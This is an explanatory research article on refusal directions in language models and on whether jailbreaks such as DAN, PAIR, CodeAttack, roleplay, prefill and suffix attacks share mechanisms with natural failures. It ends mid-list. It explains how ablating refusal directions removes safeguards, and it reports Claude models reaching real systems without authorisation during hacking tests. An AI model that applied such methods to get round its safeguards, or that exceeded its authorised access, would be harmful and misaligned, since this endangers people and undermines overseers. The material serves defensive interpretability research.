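# Whether jailbreaks and natural safety failures in language models share internal mechanisms

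## How refusal is represented inside a language model

Companies that build chat models train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do what this training taught it to refuse. In one common form, the user asks for the weapon instructions and adds a string of apparent gibberish, which a search program has tuned to make the model answer. A natural safety failure occurs without anyone using a technique to defeat the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases from tests of hacking skill. In each, a Claude model reached the internet and then gained access to an organisation's real systems without the organisation's authorisation.

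Interpretability researchers have found internal signals that make a model refuse, and that many jailbreaks weaken these signals. It is much less clear whether natural failures come from the same weakening. If they do, a model that is easy to jailbreak is probably also prone to fail in ordinary use; otherwise, resistance to jailbreaks is poor evidence of how safely a model behaves in ordinary use.

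### The residual stream and directions in it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer reads and adds to a long vector of numbers, called activations. This vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. In each layer, attention heads copy information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one, and the rest of the layer transforms what is already there. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

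The individual entries of this vector have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors of length one. The projection of an activation onto a direction is a number that measures how far the activation lies along it, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Layers read the stream through similar operations, so a later layer can compute this number and use it, for example, to make "I'm sorry" a more likely start to the reply.

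### Computing, removing and adding a refusal direction

A refusal direction is a direction in activation space that separates refused from answered requests and, in many models, can switch refusal on or off. The usual recipe comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They run the model on a set of harmful requests H and a set of harmless requests B, record the residual stream x at one layer and one token position, and subtract one average from the other:

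$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each prompt, such as its topic and wording, and leaves the overall differences between the sets. The second expression only rescales the result to length one.

With the direction in hand, one can intervene. Ablation means removing a direction, neuron or attention head from the computation to see what changes. For a direction, the experimenter subtracts the activation's component along it:

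$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

Here α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues add the difference r unscaled (α = 1) and only at the layer it came from. They ablate the component at every layer and token because a later layer could otherwise add it back.

In a toy model with two activations per token, suppose two harmful requests produce the vectors (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two harmless ones produce (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so r = (3, 4), which has length 5 and unit direction (0.6, 0.8). The harmful request at (5, 5) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the harmless one at (2, 1) has a projection of 2. Ablating the first gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. Ablating the second also gives (0.8, −0.6),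 so nothing later in this toy model could distinguish the two requests. Steering the harmless request with α = 1 moves it to (5, 5), the same vector as the harmful request.

Real models have thousands of other dimensions in which the two requests would still differ. In the toy case, the harmless average has a projection of 1.4, but ablation sets the projection to zero, so it does not turn a harmful request into a typical harmless one. The same is true in real models, where ablation can produce an activation that rarely occurs otherwise.

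Values of the steering strength α are not comparable across models, and too large a value makes a model refuse nearly everything. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) steers with a direction of length one and uses a strength of 2.5 in Llama 3 8B and 100 in Gemma 2 9B, two open chat models.

### The 2024 result

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction at each layer and token position after the user's words. They then tested the candidates on new instructions and chose the one whose ablation most reduced refusal of harmful requests. The chosen direction also had to induce refusal of harmless requests when added and barely change the model's output on harmless requests when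 ablated. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block particular output words. In Llama 3 8B, the chosen direction came from layer 12 of 32.

Ablating the chosen directions made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding them made the models refuse harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score, the share of replies to harmful requests that contain stock phrases of refusal, from 0.95 to 0.01. Counting phrases is a crude measure because a reply without these phrases can still be useless, but safety scores from a separate classifier also fell. These interventions provide causal evidence that the directions affect refusal, which is much stronger than a correlation between projections and refusals would be.

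Models do not necessarily keep refusal in one place. Joad and colleagues derived eleven directions from different sorts of refusal. These pointed different ways, though adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Newer training has also made removing refusal directions less effective in some models, but not all. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that after this removal, newer open models refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than their predecessors.

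Arditi and colleagues left open what the direction means. They use "refusal direction" as a label for what the vector does under intervention, and allow that it may represent something else, such as harm or danger, or have no tidy interpretation. The method for finding the direction cannot settle this. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful requests in such a sample and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the subtraction captures differences in both content and behaviour. The direction also separates harmful from harmless requests in base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. This suggests that content plays a part, and that chat training attached refusal to a distinction the base model already made.

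### Harmfulness as a separate direction

Separating the content of a request from the model's behaviour requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both and proposed a harmfulness direction, a direction in activation space that tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, regardless of how it then responds. This direction is again a difference between two averages, and the main change is the token at which they read the activations.

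Chat software wraps the user's words in a template, which adds a few special tokens after the request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after those markers. The model can access the full instruction from both positions. At the earlier position, activations grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, and at the later one by whether the model went on to refuse. Researchers don't always read refusal at the last token. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues selected for Llama 3 8B comes from the marker immediately after the instruction, a few tokens before the end of the prompt.

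Studies disagree about how separate the harmfulness and refusal directions are. Zhao and colleagues report that steering along the harmfulness direction changes a model's answer when asked whether a request could cause harm, while steering along the refusal direction generally does not. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also finds the two partially distinct. But *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, where it could estimate both directions, their cosine similarity (a measure of how closely they align) was 0.76 to 0.97 of its ceiling. That study could not reliably estimate a refusal direction in most of its models because they refused too consistently. Two directions can overlap heavily and still have different effects, so these results conflict less than they appear to, but a low projection on one direction is weak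 evidence about the other.

### Activation patching

A component may serve several purposes, and ablating it disrupts all of them. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from a matched run. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". After running both, the experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and one token replaced by its Eiffel Tower value. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts; if it doesn't change, the information was elsewhere. The swap leaves language and grammar alone because the prompts share them.

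The same method can be applied to refusal by comparing a harmful request that the model refuses with the same request plus a jailbreak suffix, which it answers. Copying an activation from the refused run into the answered run tests whether that activation is enough to restore refusal. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether refusal depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests can disagree. If the suffix suppresses two signals, A and B, and refusal needs both, restoring A alone does not bring refusal back, but corrupting A in the refused run breaks refusal. If either signal is enough, restoring A brings refusal back, but corrupting A in the refused run changes nothing because B is still intact.

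Redundancy of this sort exists in real models. Some attention heads become active only when others fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. They also warn that a patching result applies only to the kinds of prompt used in the experiment. This matters for comparing jailbreaks with natural failures. An experimenter can create the matched run for a suffix jailbreak by deleting the suffix. A natural failure usually has no obvious matched run, so the experimenter has to construct one and has some freedom to choose what counts as the normal case.

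### Three kinds of natural failure

The phrase "natural failure" covers events that have little in common inside the model, and studies often count them together.

Models sometimes comply with plainly harmful requests made in ordinary words, with no attack technique. Arditi and colleagues found that the models they tested complied with between 0 and 9.5 percent of such requests, depending on the model. Of the natural failures, this is the most similar to a jailbreak, because the request is harmful and the model should refuse it. Researchers can read both directions at the usual tokens and compare them with those of a refused request. The compliance rate also serves as a baseline for measuring attacks. If a model already answers 9.5 percent of plain requests, those answers should not be counted as the attack's effect.

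In other cases the request is harmless but the reply is harmful. A parent asks how to bring down a child's fever and the model recommends a dangerous dose, or someone in distress seeks comfort and the model encourages self-harm. The fever question contains nothing to refuse, so the projection on the refusal direction should be low at the end of the prompt. A low value there would help explain a jailbreak, but it doesn't explain this failure. Any signal of the danger would have to arise later, while the model is writing the reply, and a direction computed from requests may or may not detect it.

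The remaining kind is a harmful action that nobody requested. It arises when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests are examples. Anthropic later raised the count to four, adding a January 2026 case that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed this case because the set did not include the relevant transcripts. Four incidents are far fewer than the 128 harmful prompts used to compute each refusal direction. It is also unclear where to measure, since the model may make the harmful decision hundreds of steps after the user's last word. Because a hacking test calls for break-ins from the start, activation along the harmfulness direction might be high throughout, whether the target is a practice server or a stranger's.

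## What jailbreaks change inside the model

Jailbreaks change a model's internal processing in at least two ways. In masked harm, the jailbreak lowers the projection on the harmfulness direction, and the model processes the request much as it would a harmless one. In blocked refusal, the harmfulness projection stays high but the refusal projection falls, so the model answers a request it still represents as harmful. Most of the evidence is about single-prompt attacks, rather than attacks that build up over a conversation or change the model's weights.

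### Masked harm

Early work looked for one mechanism behind all jailbreaks. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector by comparing activations at the end of the instruction for the same request with and without the jailbreak, then averaging the differences across requests. The vectors for different types mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, even when the prompts had nothing obvious in common.

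They then took only jailbreaks that had succeeded, so the success rate started at 100 percent, and subtracted a vector from the activations while the model ran. The success rate fell below 14 percent on average for every vector in every model, and often to zero. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 57 to 71 percent. A vector from one type of jailbreak also stopped other types. When they instead added the vectors to the activations on plain harmful requests, the models answered between 27 and 93 percent of the requests, compared with at most 19 percent for a random vector.

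These jailbreaks have something in common, but it may come late in the process. Subtracting a jailbreak vector restores whatever the jailbreak removed, which probably includes part of the refusal signal. Restoring that signal could be enough to stop almost any jailbreak, regardless of what had weakened refusal, so stopping a jailbreak this way is weak evidence about how it works.

Ball and colleagues proposed that successful jailbreaks all reduce the perceived harm of a request. They computed a harmfulness vector from harmful requests and harmless rewrites with similar wording, then measured how closely the activations at the end of the instruction aligned with it. Successful jailbreaks lowered this alignment in most of the models, though only slightly in MPT 7B.

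How much a jailbreak lowered perceived harm did not predict how often it succeeded. In Vicuna 13B, the two types that lowered perceived harm most, which Ball and colleagues label "distractors" and "poems", succeeded on 79 and 33 percent of requests, while the most successful type reached 97 percent. In Qwen 14B, another type lowered perceived harm comparatively little and still succeeded on 97 percent of requests. If jailbreaks worked only by masking harm, the types that lowered perceived harm more should generally have succeeded more often. Ball and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks may also succeed in other ways, and described their evidence as correlational.

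It is also uncertain whether Ball and colleagues' vector measured harm. They read it at the marker that closes the user's turn, where a refusal direction can also appear, so a decrease there could reflect blocked refusal instead. They repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over all the instruction's tokens and again found reductions, but weaker ones in every model except MPT 7B.

### Blocked refusal

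Arditi and colleagues tested one gibberish jailbreak suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refuses and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length to control for the effect of adding text. At the last token of the prompt, the activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with random strings. With the jailbreak suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests.

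To find where the signal was lost, Arditi and colleagues projected the output of every attention head onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the instruction. When the suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction. This suggests that the heads usually carry information about the harmful content to the end of the prompt, and that the suffix draws their attention away from that content. But the researchers only observed the heads and did not restore their normal outputs to see whether refusal returned. Another suffix or model might also behave differently. Since the refusal direction could itself represent harm, the experiment cannot show whether the suffix blocks refusal or keeps the model from recognizing harm.

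Other work makes it more likely that at least some suffixes work by blocking refusal. Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that Vicuna still represented the request as harmful in 90 percent of successful jailbreaks, though their analysis covered only that model and two types of jailbreak (cited in Kumar and Ahuja, 2026, *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*). *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports an activation pattern that normally precedes the final refusal signal and often survives when a suffix attack suppresses that signal.

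Steering a harmless request along either direction makes the model refuse, so refusal rates cannot show whether the directions do different things. To test the distinction causally, Zhao and colleagues changed what the model has to answer. After the request, they ask whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. If the model takes the request to be harmful, it should now answer with a word of agreement, and if it takes the request to be harmless, with a word that resembles refusal.

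For a request to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes this to "No". The refusal direction therefore pushes towards "No" whether or not "No" is correct. In the ordinary setting, the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse, so it does not simply make the model agreeable.

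A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional label, and that the direction mostly produces the words a model has learned to use when it refuses. Their reply weakens the idea that the direction represents a decision to decline. The objection does not undermine the evidence that the two directions have different effects.

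Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally moved the activations at the end of the prompt closer to those of accepted requests. At the end of the instruction, however, the activations for some kinds of jailbreak were still clearly on the harmful side. They built a detector that classifies prompts using only these harmfulness activations. It correctly classified 75 percent of successful persuasion jailbreaks in Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content. Blocked refusal therefore seems to be common among persuasion attacks, but masked harm better describes the quarter of these cases in which the detector found no usable sign of harm.

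### Harm signals before and during the reply

A model that has failed to represent a request as harmful might still represent its own reply as harmful while writing it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both representations in *HARC*. For the prompt, they computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at the same places as Zhao and colleagues, from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. For the reply, they averaged the activations over its first 32 tokens and computed two more directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless replies, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful replies. They obtained the harmful replies by ablating the refusal direction so that the model would answer.

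They then compared three known attacks in Llama 3.1 8B. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR uses a second model to reword the request, and CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task.

| Input | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Negative | High | High |
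| CodeAttack | Near harmless level | Near harmless level | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

DAN is a clear case of blocked refusal, and CodeAttack is a clear case of masked harm. PAIR is harder to classify because its harmfulness projection is negative, as expected for masked harm, but its refusal projection is high and the model still answers.

The choice of layer may be one reason. These readings come from layer 27 of 32, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles. At layer 12, the directions overlap too much to tell the attacks apart this way. But layer 27 is among the late layers where a direction may only affect particular output words, so a high refusal projection there may not mean that the model is about to refuse. The PAIR result is also less stable across models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Chua and colleagues found moderately high to high values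 for PAIR on both directions in one measurement, but negative harmfulness in their layer-by-layer profile.

The finding that the harm signal returns during the reply looks more robust, and it holds in both models. In DAN and PAIR, the activations resemble those for other harmful replies. In CodeAttack, the signal is weaker but still distinguishable from a harmless reply's. Chua and colleagues argue that the signal arrives too late, after the prompt has already committed the model to answering. They plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, so the result shows only that the signal appears at some point in the reply, and it may not be strong throughout.

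Their remedy, also called HARC, is a form of extra training that ties the two directions together. For a harmful prompt, it adds this penalty:

$$L = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

The two values of p are the cosine similarities with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the target. The penalty is zero only when both similarities reach m. A similar penalty applies to the reply, and other terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

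If the attacks differ internally as the table suggests, the training should work better against attacks that leave some signal to strengthen. In Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 47 to 6 percent, but CodeAttack's fell only from 35 to 29 percent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, PAIR's rate fell from 75 to 14 percent and CodeAttack's from 42 to 34 percent. After training, the internal representations of DAN and PAIR prompts also moved towards those of plain harmful requests, while those of CodeAttack prompts stayed among the harmless ones.

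This fits the prediction, but it isn't strong evidence for the mechanism. Ordinary training on the same harmful requests and refusals, without the penalty on directions, lowered PAIR's success rate in Llama to 5 percent, slightly below the rate for HARC. It also failed against CodeAttack, whose success rate rose to 46 percent. The difference between the attacks may therefore depend more on how well any refusal training carries over to requests written as code. HARC's clearer advantage over ordinary refusal training was that the model refused fewer harmless requests.

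### Where roleplay jailbreaks interrupt refusal

Roleplay jailbreaks leave the harmful request in plain words and surround it with a fictional or professional setting, so researchers can compare how a model processes the same request with and without the setting. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) made this comparison in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, using four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic and form, and put both into four roleplay prompts. The models refused between 41 and 99 percent of the harmful requests without roleplay, depending on the model and the request set, but at most 10 percent on average with it.

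The researchers measured how well the model still separated harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. Let r be the average activation for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones, without roleplay, and let δ be the same difference with roleplay. Their score is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the original difference is intact, and 0 means nothing remains along the original direction. Suppose r = (3, 4). If roleplay changes the difference to (2.4, 3.2), the score is 20/25 = 0.8. If roleplay instead changes it to (1, 0), the score is 3/25 = 0.12, because the difference is smaller and points in a different direction.

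They computed the score over the words of the request and again over the template tokens that introduce the assistant's reply. In the later layers, when roleplay removed the refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the template tokens, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 over those tokens when the model still refused. So the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless at the request, but little of that distinction reaches the start of the reply. This is blocked refusal, which Chowdhury and colleagues call safety-relay attenuation. It is a matter of degree, since the score also falls a long way when the model refuses.

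In the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a short system message (a standing instruction to the model) and the roleplay prompts did not, so some of the change could come from the missing message. Gemma does not accept system messages, so this cannot explain the pattern in that model, where the scores were 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

To test causation, the researchers added r − δ, the part of the difference that roleplay had removed, to the activations at the start of the reply. With the best choice of layer and strength, the models refused every harmful request in the groups where roleplay had removed refusal. When the researchers instead removed the component along r from the activations for plain harmful requests, the models failed to refuse up to 96.8 percent of them. These results are exploratory because the researchers used the same requests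 to compute the directions and to test them.

Activations at the start of the reply clearly influence refusal, but it is less certain whether the edit restores the lost information about harm. In a related experiment on new requests, Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the activations towards their average when the roleplay scenario was absent. This reduced harmful compliance, but it also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma, so the edit may be pushing the models towards refusal in general.

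They also used activation patching in Llama 3.1 8B to look for the components involved. When they copied the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 from a prompt without the scenario into the same prompt with it, harmful compliance fell by 56 points. For the instructions that follow the request, replacing the output of the part of layer 10 that transforms each token separately lowered compliance by 33 points, and replacing the outputs of three attention heads in layer 12 lowered it by about 30. Different parts of one jailbreak can therefore act through different components.

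Copying in the other direction had less effect. Copying the layer 15 outputs from the prompt with the scenario into the prompt without it raised compliance by 20.5 points, and doing the same with the layer 12 heads raised it by only 1.2. Undoing these changes often stops the jailbreak, but recreating them is usually not enough to produce it, so other changes must contribute. Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to find out how the components depend on one another but could not identify a pathway.

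### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja doubt that averages over many jailbreaks can explain why a particular one works. Their method, LOCA, searches for the smallest set of internal changes that restores refusal for a single jailbreak. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits activations into many directions, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. LOCA compares the jailbreak with the original request, which the model refused. It estimates which direction at which token would move the model's first output word closest to the refusal if set to its value in the original request. It then makes that change, recalculates the estimates, and repeats.

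In Llama 3.1 8B, about six such changes were enough on average, while two earlier methods generally failed even after 20. In early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request. By the middle layers, it relied more on punctuation and on the template tokens after the request. This is consistent with the roleplay results, in which information about harm has to move from the request to the start of the reply.

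Kumar and Ahuja describe one case in detail, a persona jailbreak combined with a request about obtaining firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 made the model refuse again. One strengthened a direction that responds to harmful requests, at the token that introduces the assistant. The other weakened a direction that responds to harmless questions about writing code. The jailbreak had apparently suppressed a sign of harm and added a sign of harmlessness. Measuring only the harmfulness direction could miss the added sign.

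Such explanations can be hard to interpret. In layer 3, restoring refusal for the same jailbreak took five changes, and the last one strengthened a direction that is usually active on harmless questions, which ought to make refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread what the direction represents. The method also counts refusal as restored when the first word of the output matches that of the original refusal, even though the rest of the reply may not be a refusal.

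Jailbreaks have no single mechanism, so whether a natural failure resembles them depends on the jailbreak. A model that complies with a harmful request while its harmfulness projection stays high resembles the DAN and roleplay cases and has little in common internally with CodeAttack. If the projection is low from the start, the failure is closer to CodeAttack, and strengthening the link from perceived harm to refusal would have little effect because the harmfulness signal is weak. A comparison therefore needs separate measurements at the request, at the start of the reply and during the reply. Measuring only refusal at the end of the prompt would make DAN and CodeAttack look like the same failure.

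## What it takes for two failures to share a mechanism

Whether two failures, such as DAN and CodeAttack, share a mechanism depends on what the phrase requires. Suppose a jailbreak and a natural failure both end with a model complying with a harmful request. The claim that they share a mechanism can then have four grades:

- **Shared signal:** the same internal signal, usually the projection on the refusal direction, is low in both.
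- **Shared components:** the same attention heads, neurons or weights produce the change.
- **Shared cause:** the same thing goes wrong upstream, such as attention moving away from the harmful words.
- **Shared repair:** the same intervention restores safe behaviour in both.

Two failures can share a mechanism in one sense but not in others. A blown fuse and a power cut both leave a lamp without current, and connecting a battery to the lamp lights it in either case. The two failures have the same signal and repair but different causes.

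### Shared signals

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) measured how closely a model's activations aligned with the refusal direction under six jailbreaks. All six reduced the alignment, by up to 83 percent, and Coalson and Hong took this to suggest that the attacks suppress a shared internal mechanism. Ablating the direction disabled refusal in all four models they tested, so the signal along it clearly matters. But almost any compliance with a harmful request involves a low refusal signal, because the signal comes just before the behaviour. The shared drop therefore doesn't show by itself that the attacks lower the signal in the same way.

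The harmful requests in Zhao and colleagues' clustering experiment contained no jailbreaks, so the ones that the models answered were natural failures. At the end of the prompt, the internal states for both these failures and successful jailbreaks tend to resemble those for answered harmless requests. This similarity shows little more than that the model complied. Earlier, at the end of the instruction, the natural failures tend to resemble refused harmful requests. So do DAN prompts, but CodeAttack prompts do not.

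Whether the refusal signal looks low also depends on which tokens are measured. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is". In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the attack reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100 to 3 percent. The activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the attack cannot change the activations on the prompt. A refusal signal measured there is exactly as strong as it is without the attack, when the model refuses. Someone who measured only the prompt would conclude that the prefill attack has nothing in common with a suffix jailbreak, and would miss anything the two share once the reply begins.

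### Shared components

Two failures can involve the same attention heads without sharing a mechanism, because heads have many uses. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared two tasks with no obvious linguistic overlap and found that they shared about 78 percent of the heads involved. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that one head often produces different outputs in different tasks, so a shared head may not do the same job in both failures.

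Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how informative this overlap is, using six tasks and five models. For each task, they identified a circuit, the set of components that appears to produce the behaviour, and set those components to zero. They compared the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop from removing another task's circuit. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

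The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The circuits that the first method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), while the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

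An overlap in components between a jailbreak and a natural failure needs a baseline, such as the overlap between the jailbreak and arithmetic. Removing the shared components should also affect the two failures much more than it affects unrelated behaviour.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closer to this standard in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They scored each weight by how much it supports harmful replies, spared the weights that matter for ordinary tasks, and set between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of all weights to zero. This sharply reduced harmful replies under several kinds of jailbreak, while most other abilities changed little. Removing weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, but removing a random set of similar weights did not.

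However, these weights help produce the harmful reply, and the pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. Any failure that ends in the same sort of text probably uses the same weights, whatever caused it. A shared component this close to the output therefore has the same weakness as a shared refusal signal as evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Shared causes and shared repairs

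To show that two failures share a cause, researchers have to change the suspected cause and see whether both failures go away. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, used this kind of intervention to study one way a model can lose refusal. They computed a direction for a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent, though more than half of the replies were incoherent rather than harmful. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 raised refusal only to 2.6 percent, while adding it at layer 22 raised it to 42.8 percent. The persona therefore seems to interfere after the model has computed the refusal signal.

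Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8 percent. This is the paper's headline result, but it was close to guaranteed because the researchers had added the direction at that layer. The result from layer 22 is better evidence. Removing the persona direction there restored refusal to 85.9 percent, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6 percent. To claim that a natural failure has the same cause, researchers would need to find a similar rise along the persona direction in that failure, then show that removing the direction makes the model refuse.

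A repair that fixes two failures is good evidence that they share a mechanism only if it is specific to those failures, because a repair that acts on refusal itself can work whatever caused them. Most of the eleven refusal directions that Joad and colleagues added to their models made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests as well. Kwon restored refusal by overwriting activations at the start of the reply with an average taken from harmful prompts, but an average from harmless prompts worked just as well.

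### Three altered models with similar harmful output

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared failures that look almost the same in a model's behavior. They altered the weights of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate harmful answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own answers when a judge model rated them as worse violations of a safety policy. Abliteration edited the weights so that selected parts of the model could no longer write along the refusal direction. All the altered models then answered plain harmful requests, and their answers scored near the maximum of 5 for harmfulness.

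Kabir and Tiganj next asked each model to rate whether harmful requests violated safety policy. In a separate test, they told it to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering. They also measured how much of the original refusal signal remained, and tried to restore it. If p is the projection on the refusal direction in the altered model and p₀ is the projection in the original model for the same prompt, the repair is

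$$x' = x + \lambda\,(p_0 - p)\,\hat r$$

With λ = 1, the projection returns exactly to its original value and the rest of the activation is unchanged. If λ is larger, the projection overshoots that value.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates harmful requests as violations | Much less than the original | About as much as the original | Less in Qwen, about as much in Llama |
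| Harmfulness when told to reflect, Qwen | 4.8 → 4.1 | 5.0 → 1.0 | Moderate fall |
| Harmfulness when told to reflect, Llama | 4.9 → 2.5 | 5.0 → 2.7 | Larger fall than in Qwen |
| Refusal signal that remains | Less than after reinforcement learning | Most of the three | Almost none |
| Effect of restoring the signal | None | Partial | Strong |

Fine-tuning and abliteration both weaken the refusal signal, so comparing the signal alone would group them together. Restoring the signal repaired the abliterated models but did not help the fine-tuned ones, which must have had other damage. After reinforcement learning, the models still rated the requests as harmful and kept more of the signal, but it no longer controlled their behaviour in the same way.

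Kabir and Tiganj describe fine-tuned models as barely responsive to the instruction to reflect, but this is true only of Qwen. In Llama, the fine-tuned model's score fell as far as that of the model trained with reinforcement learning. They also used a learning rate 100 times higher for fine-tuning, which may explain some of the extra damage, and they did not repeat the training with different random seeds. The experiment shows that similar harmful output can accompany different internal changes, but it is weaker evidence that each method always causes the changes in the table.

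In an earlier experiment that supports the general point, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (*No Two Devils Alike*, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on either ten harmful answers or ten examples that gave it a new identity. Either set raised its harmfulness score from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5. The harmful answers weakened the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests after layer 19, while the new identity left it almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness signal largely survives malicious fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with the poor ratings from Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuned models, but a model can lose the ability to report a signal it still has, and heavier training may also do more damage.

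### From a shared mechanism to a prediction

A shared mechanism would be useful to know about because jailbreaks are easy to test and natural failures are often rare. The refusal threshold is the level of perceived harm at which a model becomes more likely to refuse than to comply. Call the distance between the perceived harm of a request and this threshold the model's margin. The argument that a model which is easy to jailbreak will also fail more often in ordinary use then has four premises:

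1. Jailbreaks succeed by using up the margin.
2. Ordinary conditions, such as a long document or an unusual format, reduce the same margin.
3. Some models have larger margins than others, and these differences are the same in attack tests and in ordinary use.
4. Ordinary conditions sometimes reduce the margin enough to cause a failure.

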